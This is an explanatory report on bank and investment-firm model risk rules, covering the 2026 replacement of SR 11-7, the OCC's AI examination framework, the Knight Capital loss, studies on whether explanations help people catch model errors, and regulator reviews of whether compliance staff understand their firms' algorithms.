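The 2026 replacement defines effective challenge much as SR 11-7 did, but it omits most of the arrangements that made such challenge likely. Both definitions describe objective experts who can get a model changed, and the new one mentions independence explicitly. The omissions include the advice on pay, the authority to restrict models and the general rule that validators should have no stake in the result.

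On independence, the Federal Reserve now states that the quality of validation depends on "the rigor and effectiveness of the review" and not on organisational structure. Under SR 11-7, supervisors were also supposed to judge independence "by actions and outcomes", but the guidance included a general rule about who should validate. Under the new text, a bank could put its validators under the head of lending and argue, perhaps correctly, that their reviews are rigorous. But an examiner can check reporting lines on an organisation chart in minutes, whereas judging the rigour of a review takes technical skill that supervisors lack.

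The new definition of a model is also narrower, covering only complex methods. It excludes simple arithmetic, such as the sums in a spreadsheet, and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. SR 11-7 had warned that spreadsheets and other user-built tools were particularly prone to model risk. A statistical model that runs in a spreadsheet, like the one JPMorgan used before its "London Whale" trading losses of 2012, would presumably still count as a model.

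The agencies also relaxed their approach to conceptual soundness. They now suggest that, for some models, evaluating the theoretical construction may be less practical than using interpretability measures, which estimate how much each input affected an output, or comparing the model with others. This is realistic for machine learning models, which often have little theory to evaluate. However, comparing two models shows only whether they agree, and both may make the same mistake. SR 11-7 warned that a good match with a benchmark could give a bank false comfort.

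The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Generative AI produces content such as text, and agentic AI takes actions, such as making payments, with some autonomy. The agencies leave banks to determine appropriate controls for these systems through their own risk management. The guidance's principles still apply to other AI models, such as machine learning models that predict defaults.

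The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, also rescinded the model risk booklet in the agency's handbook for examiners. The agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" covering banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. They had still not issued it in June, according to Quartz (2026), and it is unclear whether they have since.

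### An examiners' framework for "super intelligence"

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin issued on 4 November, introduced a framework to help examiners evaluate the systems that the April guidance left out. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI, taken from a recent executive order. It does not imply that a system is more intelligent than people.

The OCC suggests that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of failure or misuse increase. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents. This is a sensible way to rank risks, but a bank that knows a system is dangerous may still have nobody who understands it.

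The OCC's suggestions on human review describe two roles, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary. A human "in the loop" gives approval in advance, while a human "on the loop" monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. How involved the human should be may depend on how much harm the system could do, how autonomous it is, how many actions it takes and whether they can be undone. Neither role requires understanding the system, so neither amounts to effective challenge.

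Under the framework, uses with serious consequences may warrant more independent validation. But Morrison Foerster also report that a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks to factors such as how fast a system changes, whether it can give different answers to the same question and how far it relies on a supplier. These factors make checking harder, and some of them make it more necessary. If a supplier updates its model every month, an annual review is of little use, which is a reason to check more often but not to make the checks less independent.

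The framework groups independent challenge with internal audit under assurance, which concerns evidence that controls continue to work. SR 11-7 gave challenge a larger role, making it a guiding principle for managing model risk from development onwards.

None of this creates expectations for banks, which are not even expected to use the framework to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The suggestions mostly use "may" and "could". The document may still influence banks, because it shows them what examiners are likely to ask about, and their lawyers are already summarising it. State supervisors, who oversee about 79% of American banks, have taken a similar route. Their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners in September, according to Pape's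 *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

### Relief or removal

The agencies present the April change as proportionate relief, and the OCC describes it as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and focus examinations on risk. The American Bankers Association welcomed the guidance as making room for responsible innovation, according to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an American Banker opinion column that criticizes the change. The column concedes that SR 11-7 suited statistical models and that applying it rigidly to language models was slowing their careful adoption.

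The 2026 replacement can fairly be called relief for small banks. A community bank that buys one credit scorecard gains little from elaborate governance. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that its guidance did not require annual validation.

The exclusion of generative and agentic AI is harder to defend as proportionate, because it depends on the technology rather than the bank's size or the risk. The largest bank in the country could let an AI agent move customers' money with no interagency guidance on who should validate it, while its twenty-variable credit scorecard would still be covered. American Banker makes the essential criticism that removing a framework because it does not fit is different from leaving nothing in its place. The OCC's November framework fills part of the gap, but it applies only to the OCC's own examiners and sets no expectations for banks.

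The agencies could have kept effective challenge for the excluded systems and left the choice of tests open. Defenders of the exclusion are right that some tests may not work on these systems. A back-test compares predictions with outcomes, and a system that writes letters or handles complaints may not make any predictions. But a bank can still have someone competent and independent examine such a system, and give that person the power to stop it.

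Banks may keep their validators without being told to. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May that banks were relying on "existing risk-management frameworks" to guide their use of AI, Quartz reported. Large banks have spent fifteen years building validation teams and are unlikely to dismantle them quickly. The danger is probably a gradual decline, because these teams compete for money and staff with departments that bring in revenue, and can no longer warn managers that examiners will criticise the bank for cutting corners.

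Other changes in supervision weaken that warning further. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that in August the two agencies adopted new standards that direct examiners to focus on material financial risks rather than on process and documentation. Much of a validator's work is process and documentation, and skipping it may cause no visible loss for years. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap such limits on examiners, arguing that they could obstruct the oversight needed to stay ahead of risks from AI.

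By contrast, Guideline E-23, which Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published in September 2025, explicitly includes AI and machine-learning methods in its definition of a model. It covers insurers as well as banks and has no asset threshold, but OSFI scales its expectations to the institution and to the risk of each model. A regulator can therefore be proportionate without exempting the newest systems. E-23 takes effect in May 2027, so it is too early to tell whether Canadian banks will understand their AI better than American banks do.

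## What it means to understand a model

Understandability, the first of the five conditions, holds if a person can understand the model, but people use "understand" to mean at least four things. A programmer can read the code of a bank's credit model and say what each line does. A manager can know what the model is for, which facts about an applicant it uses and what rules it applies to them. An experienced loan officer may be able to predict that the model will refuse an applicant without knowing either the code or the rules. Explaining the mechanism is harder, because it means tracing an output through the steps that produced it, well enough to say what would have changed it.

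Someone who carefully reads the code of a short hand-written program will also understand most of why it makes the decisions it does. With machine learning, a person could spend a morning reading all the code that runs a neural network and still not know why it refused any applicant.

| Kind of understanding | Rules that ask for it | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | RTS 6, Article 3, and the FINRA rule, for some technical staff | Coding mistakes | Patterns a model learned in training |
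| Knowing the purpose and rules | RG 255; ESMA's suitability guidelines; RTS 6, Article 2 | Misuse; a question the designers forgot | Coding mistakes; faulty installation |
| Predicting the outputs | None directly, though SR 11-7's sensitivity analysis came close | Outputs that surprise an expert | Outputs that are predictable and wrong |
| Explaining the mechanism | SR 11-7, for conceptual soundness; ESMA's 2026 briefing, if read strictly | Conditions in which the model will fail, before they arise | A difference between the design and what is running |

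Oversight requires someone who can tell when an output is wrong, and none of the four guarantees that. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) makes this point about language models. It distinguishes simulatability, or whether an explanation helps people predict what a model will do, from verifiability, or whether it helps them judge if an answer is correct. A loan officer who can predict every refusal may never have asked whether the refusals are sensible. Judging that requires some knowledge of lending that does not come from the model.

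### A decision tree and its replacement

Suppose a robo-adviser asks ten questions, each with four possible answers, and recommends one of four portfolios. Customers can answer the questions in 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, ways. A reviewer who spent one minute on each set of answers would need 17,476 hours, or almost nine years of full-time work.

But suppose the algorithm is a short decision tree, a sequence of if-then rules, and it uses only three of the ten answers: when the customer will need the money, how big a loss they could afford, and what they would do if the market fell.

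| Step | Rule | Portfolio | Sets of answers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needs the money within two years (one answer of four) | Cash | 262,144 |
| 2 | Otherwise, could not afford any loss (one answer of four) | Cautious | 196,608 |
| 3 | Otherwise, will not need the money for ten years (one of four) and would not sell after a fall (two of four) | Growth | 98,304 |
| 4 | Everyone else | Balanced | 491,520 |

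A reviewer who has never written a program can check these rules in an afternoon. The rules cover every customer, because step 4 takes whoever is left. Nobody who needs the money soon can end up in the growth portfolio, because step 1 removes them. The reviewer can also see that question seven asks about credit-card debt but no rule uses the answer. For this tree, knowing the rules is enough to predict and explain every output, if the software follows them.

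The tree has to be short, though. One that branched on all ten questions could have 1,048,576 endpoints, and reading it would be no easier than checking every customer. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, cites research suggesting that people can understand only about seven rules or nodes.

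Now the firm replaces the tree with a machine-learning model trained on 50,000 recommendations by human advisers. The purpose and the questionnaire stay the same. The firm can still document both, along with the training data, but it cannot document the rules, because nobody wrote any. All ten answers may now matter, and the effect of one may depend on the other nine. The tree recommended cash to everyone who needed the money within two years, so the reviewer could reason about 262,144 sets of answers at once. Testing the learned model on one such customer shows only what it recommends to that customer, because a different answer about debt might change the result.

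The reviewer could check a sample. If the model gives good advice on all of 300 randomly chosen sets of answers, the reviewer can be 95% confident that it gives bad advice on no more than about 1% of all possible sets. But 1% is more than 10,000 sets, and they may all describe the same sort of person, perhaps someone close to retirement with a large mortgage.

A computer helps more, because it could probably run the model on all 1,048,576 sets of answers in minutes and list every case that breaks a rule the reviewer can state, such as "no growth portfolio for anyone who needs the money within two years". This recovers much of what the tree offered, but only for mistakes the reviewer has thought of. It also works only because the questionnaire is short. If customers describe their plans to a language model in their own words, nobody can list all the possible inputs.

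ASIC expects firms to review and update an algorithm when the market or the law changes, which is also harder with the learned model. An employee can edit one rule of the tree without changing the others, but retraining the learned model may alter any of its recommendations, so the reviewer has to start the review again.

### Knight Capital's forgotten code

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes through its order router, even though programmers had written the router line by line and so it was not opaque in the way a learned model is. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

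The router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to exchanges and other trading venues. It still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter stopped Power Peg once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the yes-or-no setting, or flag, that had once switched Power Peg on.

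A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second check. On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and so kept trading. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, leaving Knight with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and short positions of about $3.15 billion.

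Knight's staff knew what the router was for and what the new code was supposed to do. From about 8 a.m. an internal system had sent a group of them 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and people generally did not read them. When trading began, senior employees saw a huge position building up in one account. That account collected positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where this one came from. The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, and those servers began running Power Peg as well.

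The fault at Knight was in old code that one machine was still running, so someone could have read every line of the new code and found nothing wrong. Knowing the router's rationale, risks and rules as its designers intended them would not have revealed the fault either. An algorithm as designed is only part of the deployed system, which at Knight also included a nine-year-old function, a recycled flag and a stream of unread e-mails. Knight's compliance department led a review of the firm's trading controls in 2011, but the review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

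Knight had simpler remedies available than a deeper understanding of its software. According to the SEC, double-checking the installation could have averted the whole episode. Knight also lacked any control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, a check that works even when nobody knows what has gone wrong. Understanding would have mattered more during the attempted repair, because anyone who knew what the flag did in the old code would have left the seven good servers alone or disconnected all eight. A kill function like the one RTS 6 now requires in Europe would have limited the loss if somebody had been willing to use it before finding the cause. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

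### Whether understanding helps people catch errors

Knight's staff did not know about the old code. But studies have found that people often miss a model's mistakes even when they have the relevant facts about it in front of them.

In the best-known experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a simple statistical model (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). Everyone saw the same predictions, but the model used either two features of the apartment or eight, and its weights were either shown or hidden. In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-feature model with its weights were the best at guessing what it would predict. They did not follow it any more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model with its weights hidden, although most would have done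 better to follow it.

For the last apartment, the experimenters deliberately chose one that the model would price far too high. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $350,000 per bathroom. People who could see that figure corrected the price less than people who could not. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices produced the same result.

The researchers suspected information overload, and the later experiments support that explanation. When participants estimated the prices before they saw the model, those with a clear model corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of the clear model almost disappeared.

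In *Credit where credit is due*, a research note from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested something much closer to the robo-adviser's tree. They paid 8,860 British adults to judge five credit decisions made by a decision tree. Three of the decisions were wrong. The control group saw a description of all the data available to the tree. Another group saw which data the tree used, how much each item mattered and the exact rule.

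| Decision | Correct judgements, control group | Change for those shown the rule |
|---|---|---|
| All five decisions | 82% | −7 points |
| Wrong: incorrect data about the applicant | 92% | No difference |
| Wrong: the tree relied on one fact alone | 77% | −18 points |
| Wrong: the tree ignored relevant facts | 51% | −20 points |

The people who saw the rule were also slightly more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision. The other details they saw explain part of their worse performance, but they still did between 2 and 12 points worse on the wrong decisions than a group that saw everything except the rule. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see a rule check whether the algorithm followed it and forget to ask whether the rule is good. Someone reviewing the robo-adviser's four rules could easily confirm that the software applies them and not notice that they ignore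 credit-card debt.

One reservation is that a decision counted as wrong if it disagreed with the researchers' own prediction of missed payments. In one case, the tree rejected an applicant earning £180,000 because they had debts that had gone to collectors, and some lenders would have done the same.

Newer studies mostly find that people struggle to reject wrong answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two best candidate answers to questions it had low confidence about. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they used a biased AI that came with explanations, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias.

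Other results are more encouraging. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people decide on eight loan applications. Participants were more accurate when given counterfactual explanations, which state what would have changed the outcome, but not when given lists of the features behind the AI's prediction. They found the counterfactual explanations harder to understand. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, describes a study in which explanations made clinicians better at accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. *Knowing (not) to know* reports two experiments in which explanations brought human experts' confidence closer to their performance. The effect of explanations seems to depend heavily on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found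 that an explanation made people more confident but no more accurate in one task, while in another, explanations were associated with the best recovery from the AI's errors.

Most of these participants had a few minutes with an unfamiliar model, whereas a bank's validator has weeks and can run tests. The experiments are therefore a better guide to how well an employee will review a sample of advice, or judge whether a trading alert is serious, than to how well a validator will do. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* reports that people rely less on bad advice if they have to form their own judgement before seeing it, which is consistent with the apartment results. So a firm could have its reviewers write down what they would recommend to a customer before they see the algorithm's recommendation. None of the robo-advice or trading rules described above requires this.

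### Why existing rules fit complex AI badly

Supervisors wrote most of their model rules for models that an expert could explain. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States, including SR 11-7, which was then still in force. Few of these guidelines mention explainability, but many of their provisions depend on it. If nobody can say how a model reaches its results, a validator cannot judge whether it is conceptually sound and a board cannot challenge it. In a deep neural network, thousands of parameters interact, so nobody can conclusively attribute an output to particular inputs. Language models add a further difficulty because they generate each word partly at random and may give different answers to the same question.

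Banks also have to rate their models by risk and examine the riskiest ones most closely. Complexity raises the rating, so banks face the strictest demands for explanation on the models that are hardest to explain. The guidelines differ on models bought from suppliers. SR 11-7 allowed banks to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarks when a supplier would not reveal how its model worked, while the central bank of the United Arab Emirates regards a supplier's model as unfit for purpose if the firm does not fully understand it.

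Firms can apply explanation techniques to a finished model. A common one, SHAP, divides a prediction among the inputs. It might, for example, attribute 40% of the effect on a driver's insurance premium to driving history. Another, LIME, fits a simple model to the complex one's behaviour around a single case. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that such explanations may misrepresent how the model reached its decision and may change drastically after a small change in the data. There is also no agreed test of whether an explanation is correct. Firms cannot rely on a language model's written reasoning either, since it may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and researchers can trace the model's internal steps only in part.

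The paper proposes that firms should justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, for example by showing how much better it performs in a range of scenarios. For critical decisions, supervisors could require either an inherently explainable model or several explanation techniques together. The paper also proposes a waiver for models that fall somewhat short of the standard for explanation but perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. The firm would have to test the stability of the model's outputs often, monitor them continuously and install circuit breakers that stop the model in extreme conditions. If a bank used such a model to calculate its regulatory capital, supervisors could restrict it to certain kinds of exposure or set a stricter minimum for the result.

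Knight's losses support the case for circuit breakers, since an automatic limit on the firm's positions would have stopped the router while staff were still guessing what was wrong. But a circuit breaker responds only to what someone chose to measure. The waiver also relies on evidence that a model has outperformed others in the past. A model that beat its rivals through ten calm years may have learned a pattern that fails in a recession, and an explanation of its mechanism might have exposed that weakness. The waiver is reasonable for models whose mistakes show up quickly, but much riskier for others.

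### When testing can replace explanation

One objection to these rules is that engineers and doctors safely use many things they cannot explain, so it may be unfair to demand more of a bank. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. They could do so because human biology changes little from decade to decade, the tablet stays the same, and it is clear within hours whether a headache has gone. A bad reaction also harms one patient at a time. Even so, doctors did not connect aspirin with Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness in children, until around 1980.

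Behavioural testing can replace knowledge of the mechanism only when the tested cases resemble those the model will be used on, the results are clear and arrive soon, the system does not change after the test, and the firm can absorb the failures that the test missed. A model that flags stolen credit cards meets these conditions fairly well. Customers report most fraud within weeks, and the bank can refund them. Thieves change their methods, so the bank has to keep testing, but it will soon find out if the model has stopped working.

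Retirement advice is hard to judge by its results. Whether a portfolio suited a customer may not become clear for thirty years, and by then any flaw in the model will have affected every customer who gave similar answers. Testing is also a weak way to find rare failures. To be 95% confident that a model fails in fewer than one case in 10,000, a firm needs to test about 30,000 representative cases without a failure. If the model fails only in a market crash, tests under normal market conditions will not reveal the problem, however many the firm runs.

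Doctors who could not explain how aspirin worked still knew the dose, what it was for and which patients should avoid it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends something similar for medical AI, that clinicians know a system's intended use, its limitations, how uncertain it is and what evidence supports it. The comparison with medicine therefore shows that a firm can sometimes do without an explanation of a model's mechanism, but not that it can do without people who understand the model in other ways. For the fraud model, those people need to know which cases the tests covered, how long complaints take to arrive and what error rate should make the bank switch the model off. Retirement advice has no comparable test, so the firm should keep the four rules unless the learned model is clearly better by some standard that the firm can check today.

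## Evidence on whether staff at trading and advice firms understand the algorithms

The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), provides the most direct evidence on how well the staff who are required to understand their firm's algorithms do so. It covers ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. RTS 6 had by then applied for more than seven years, long enough for a firm to train or hire compliance staff with the general understanding that Article 2 requires.

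### Ten trading firms under RTS 6

The FCA chose a mix of large, medium and small firms. It read each firm's latest self-assessment under RTS 6, its validation report and the supporting documents, then requested data and met the firms to look into particular areas. It does not mention testing any employees, so its comments on their knowledge are supervisors' judgments based on this material and these meetings. A firm with good paperwork may have looked more competent than it was.

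In some firms, compliance staff had excellent technical knowledge and strongly challenged how the firm ran its algorithms. Some also talked to developers before an algorithm went live, often questioning them closely about how it worked and how it would behave in the market. In other firms, compliance staff had weaker technical knowledge, which limited what they could challenge, and they took less part in the main stages of algorithmic trading. Some firms relied on their risk function instead, so people outside the trading desk may have understood the algorithms even where the compliance team was weak.

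All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls, such as limits that block an order if it is too large or too far from the market price. But some compliance staff had a weak understanding of how the controls worked. Presumably other people had set the limits, so adequate controls are poor evidence that compliance staff are competent.

Some firms' self-assessments left out whole parts of RTS 6, including compliance training and IT outsourcing. These firms may still have trained their staff. But the self-assessment is supposed to cover every requirement, and a firm that leaves out training may not notice that its compliance officers' knowledge is out of date.

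The FCA gives no counts for any of this, only words such as "some" and "most". If "some" meant three of the ten firms, the true share among all such firms could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, even if the FCA had picked the ten at random. Strong and weak compliance teams both exist under the same rule, but ten firms are too few to show which is more common.

### Staff who learn from the programmers

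People inside the firms describe how the weakness arises. Culley interviewed 19 practitioners in spring and summer 2021 for *Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II* (2023). Thirteen held senior posts at investment firms, three were regulators, two were experts in trade surveillance and one advised firms on their algorithmic trading controls.

One senior compliance professional doubted that his firm complied with Article 2. He called knowledge "siloed" and thought very few people outside the trading desk and the developers had even a basic understanding of what each algorithm did. Several firms had tried to spread this knowledge by keeping a register of their algorithms, as the FCA recommends. Interviewees thought the registers were only partly effective, because even a register in layman's terms requires some knowledge and because people take it for granted. The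 FCA's later review supports this view. By 2025 most of the ten firms had complete registers, many very detailed, but compliance knowledge still varied.

RTS 6 requires "continuous contact" between compliance staff and technical experts. Another compliance professional, who had held senior roles at several firms, said the problem with this is that most compliance staff have no background in algorithmic trading, so they can only go by what the programmer tells them.

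His remedy was to recruit monitors from the trading floor. Someone who did not succeed as a trader may still understand the traders' work very well, and he thought the best monitors would be people who had done the programming or the trading themselves. He also wanted staff who monitor algorithmic trading to sit examinations. Culley takes up this idea and proposes that regulators make qualifications compulsory for key staff. The FCA already prescribes examinations for people who give investment advice to retail clients, but not for wholesale trading.

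Compulsory qualifications are a plausible idea, but the only support for them is one interviewee's wish and Culley's own reasoning. A course could teach a lawyer how a price limit works or what a machine-learning model is, which would help an officer ask better questions. One interviewee with a long career in algorithmic compliance admitted that being unable to read code limited how useful he could be. However, Article 2 is about the firm's own algorithms, which no outside examiner could cover. The interviewee who could not read code had also noticed more people arriving with experience of Python, a programming language, so recruitment may solve part of the problem without a new rule.

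Culley also reports that practitioners knew the requirements of RTS 6 well and broadly supported its aims, and that most of their firms had done their best to comply. Several firms studied an algorithm's strategy and its likely effect on the market before approving it. One firm ran its own tests to a much higher standard than the trading venues required. Exceptions included a firm that hired consultants about a month before the rules took effect and asked them to do the minimum.

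Culley found that some practitioners who understood RTS 6 lacked knowledge of algorithms, code and trading strategies. The FCA found much the same in 2025, when most firms understood the requirements better than at its previous review but technical knowledge in compliance teams remained uneven. Firms seem to learn the rule faster than the technology, which is not very surprising, since the rule is public and has hardly changed since 2018, while the algorithms are private and change all the time.

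Culley's sample has two weaknesses that probably bias the findings in opposite directions. Culley recruited the interviewees through professional contacts and referrals, and some of the people who declined said they did not know enough. Those who took part are therefore likely to know more than their colleagues. But the harshest remarks come from a few people. One interviewee made all the comments on dependence on programmers, recruitment from trading floors and examinations, and another made the one on siloed knowledge. These remarks describe a way competence can fail, but they cannot show how often it does.

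### Small firms and large ones

An earlier review, the FCA's *Algorithmic Trading Compliance in Wholesale Markets* (2018), found that in most of the smaller firms that specialised in algorithmic trading, compliance staff took part from development to launch but did not necessarily know enough to ask the right questions. In larger firms with more complex businesses, compliance staff were not always fully involved, though those firms with a dedicated team for electronic trading generally did better. The review also found that some senior managers knew too little about their firm's algorithms, particularly where algorithmic trading was not the firm's speciality.

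In a firm of thirty people, the compliance officer may sit a few desks from the developers but also has to handle customer complaints and check advertisements, which Culley's interviewees named as competing demands. A bank can afford specialists, but it has hundreds of developers on several continents, and a specialist who first hears about an algorithm on the day of the final sign-off can do little. Hiring would therefore help the small firm more than the bank, which mainly needs to involve the experts it already has.

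Small firms did worst in a study of Germany's High-Frequency Trading Act of 2013, which inspired much of RTS 6. The Act requires firms to mark each order with a number that identifies the algorithm behind it, and to assign a new number after any material change. A firm can hardly comply unless somebody knows which steps led to an order and whether the latest change to the code is material, although the Act does not state that anyone must understand the algorithm. The study, *What is an algorithm?* (Coombs, 2016), draws on 15 interviews with 20 people in 2014 and 2015, including regulators, market surveillance staff and compliance officers.

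The smaller trading firms that Coombs spoke to complied in name only or openly failed to comply. They admitted they lacked technical resources and money, and their compliance managers did not see the point of the rule. Somewhat larger firms interpreted it loosely. One had no systematic method for deciding when a changed algorithm needed a new number, saying that its algorithms rarely changed in any way that mattered.

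Results were inconsistent across the industry. One firm had assigned four numbers since it began to comply, while another issued thousands a year. Differences in trading alone probably don't explain so large a gap, but the gap does not prove that the first firm did not understand its algorithms. Equally sophisticated firms also disagreed about what counted as a material change. One used a formula that weighted each setting of an algorithm, and another gave its programmers sheets of examples and let them judge. One compliance officer told Coombs that when a rule was unclear or made no sense, he changed it. This required some confidence in his own understanding, which may not have been justified.

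In 2025 the FCA found that firms varied significantly in sophistication and compliance, even after allowing for the nature, scale and complexity of their trading.

### Algorithms that firms buy

Firms know least about algorithms that someone else wrote. When German regulators consulted the industry about the numbering rule, they found that only some of the largest high-frequency traders could supply documents explaining how their algorithms worked. The regulators estimated that these firms made up about 20% of the market. Trading desks at banks had often adopted algorithms only because clients wanted them. They told the regulators that the algorithm came from another company and that they did not know exactly how it worked. A regulator told Coombs that these desks saw their role as just pushing a button.

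The FCA's ten firms were better placed, since most of them used algorithms they had written themselves. But some of those that bought algorithms lacked a good technical understanding of how the supplier had developed them. Firms that bought algorithms also relied on the supplier's simulations to find out how the algorithms would behave in a stressed market. RTS 6 makes these firms fully responsible for the algorithms, even though they have not done this testing themselves.

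Buying software is still often sensible. Most investment firms cannot afford to build their own systems, and one of Culley's interviewees pointed out that a supplier can adapt its software to a new regulation once for a hundred clients. Another complained that mergers had left only a few suppliers and that costs were rising rapidly. A firm short of money may spend less on its own experts and rely even more on the supplier's. In an international group, the people who choose the software may work in another country. An interviewee at one British firm said that its American parent made all such decisions.

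Culley proposes regulating the suppliers. A "recognised software vendor" would stress-test the algorithms it sells, keep the register of them and submit to outside reviews, and its senior staff would be personally accountable. This would put the duty on the people who know what the algorithms do, and would give the regulator fewer and better registers to read. It would also raise prices, and firms would still need their own staff, who know the firm's clients and how much it can afford to lose.

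ESMA's 2026 briefing follows that division in its advice on pre-trade controls. It advises that a firm using a supplier's system should not rely fully on the supplier to set the limits, and should help choose limits that reflect the risks the firm wants to take. An employee can do this without knowing how the algorithm picks its trades. For example, a compliance officer at a small broker might know that a £50 million order must be a mistake, even if they couldn't explain any of the algorithm's orders.

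### Advice firms and lenders

Evidence on financial advice is weaker, because regulators have looked at firms' procedures more than at what their staff know. ASIC's *Beware the gap* (2024) examined 23 licensed firms in banking, credit, insurance and financial advice. The firms reported 624 uses of AI that affected consumers and were running or in development in December 2023. ASIC met 12 of the firms in June 2024 but did not test whether any of the systems gave good results. The expectation in Regulatory Guide 255 that someone should understand the algorithm applies only to automated advice, so it does not cover, for example, a bank's credit score.

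Most systems in use relied on established techniques whose results people could explain, although firms were moving towards more opaque ones. Many firms depended heavily on other companies' models, which made up at least half of the models at 13 of the 23 firms and all of them at four. Shadow AI Watch, a website that summarised the findings, reports that such models accounted for 30% of all uses.

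One lender in the review used a model to predict whether applicants would default, and the score could lead it to refuse credit or offer less. About ten months after launch, an internal report to a senior committee stated that the lender had developed the model with "limited understanding" of the supplier's platform. Critical parts of the documentation were missing. The report called the model a "black box" because nobody could explain its variables or how they affected an applicant's score. The lender kept using it for several months before switching to a simpler model it could explain.

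ASIC rightly presents this as a warning, because the lender scored real applicants for more than ten months with a model it did not understand. But someone in the firm noticed the problem, told senior people and got the model replaced. Recognising that an explanation is missing takes some competence. That competence would have been more useful before the launch, when a validator following SR 11-7 would have asked for the documentation. Nobody knows whether the model treated applicants badly, and the internal report described it as stable.

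According to Corrs, an Australian law firm, Australia's prudential regulator looked at AI in large banks, insurers and pension funds in late 2025. It then wrote to the industry with minimum expectations for boards and executives, covering knowledge of AI and reliance on suppliers. Directors who understand AI in general may ask better questions, but they are unlikely to find the fault in a particular model, so a firm would still need staff below them who can.

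In the United States, the SEC's examiners have found widespread faults at robo-advisers. No American rule described so far requires these firms to employ someone who understands the algorithm. The examiners wanted to know how the firms worked and how they met their duties to clients, according to Dechert's *SEC Division of Examinations Issues Risk Alert Regarding Electronic Investment Advice* (2021). Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *The SEC Declares “You All Fail* (2021) reports that the examiners deliberately picked firms with different business models, types of client and amounts of money under management. Nearly all of the firms received a deficiency letter, which lists faults for the firm to correct.

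That result is less damning than it sounds, because the letters also covered matters such as protecting clients' passwords. *SEC Staff Issues Risk Alert on Robo-Advisers*, a summary by the compliance software company CSS RegTech, reports the more relevant finding that many advisers had no policies or procedures specific to robo-advice, including any for assessing whether their algorithms performed as intended. The developers at such a firm may have understood the algorithm well, but if it began to recommend the wrong portfolios, the firm might have learned of it from a customer.

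### Whether a duty makes staff more competent

The larger firms in Coombs's study provide the best sign that rules can improve competence. Compliance officers recalled that traders used to dismiss them and saw no need to explain their algorithms in detail. The numbering rule changed this, because compliance officers could not apply it until traders had explained what their algorithms did. Compliance officers also had to learn the technical side of trading. At one firm, they sat in the trading room and watched traders modify their code, and a trader who thought a change was too small to need a new number had to explain why.

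Coombs heard this from people who were describing their own rise in importance, and he calls his findings tentative. The mechanism is still convincing. The German rule gave compliance officers a task they could not do without learning about the algorithms. Article 2 of RTS 6 requires a general understanding but sets no task that would show when staff lack it. A regulator who wants competent staff might do better to require work that only competent staff can do, such as explaining in writing how each change to an algorithm is likely to affect its orders. Some firms would not do this work, as the small German firms show.

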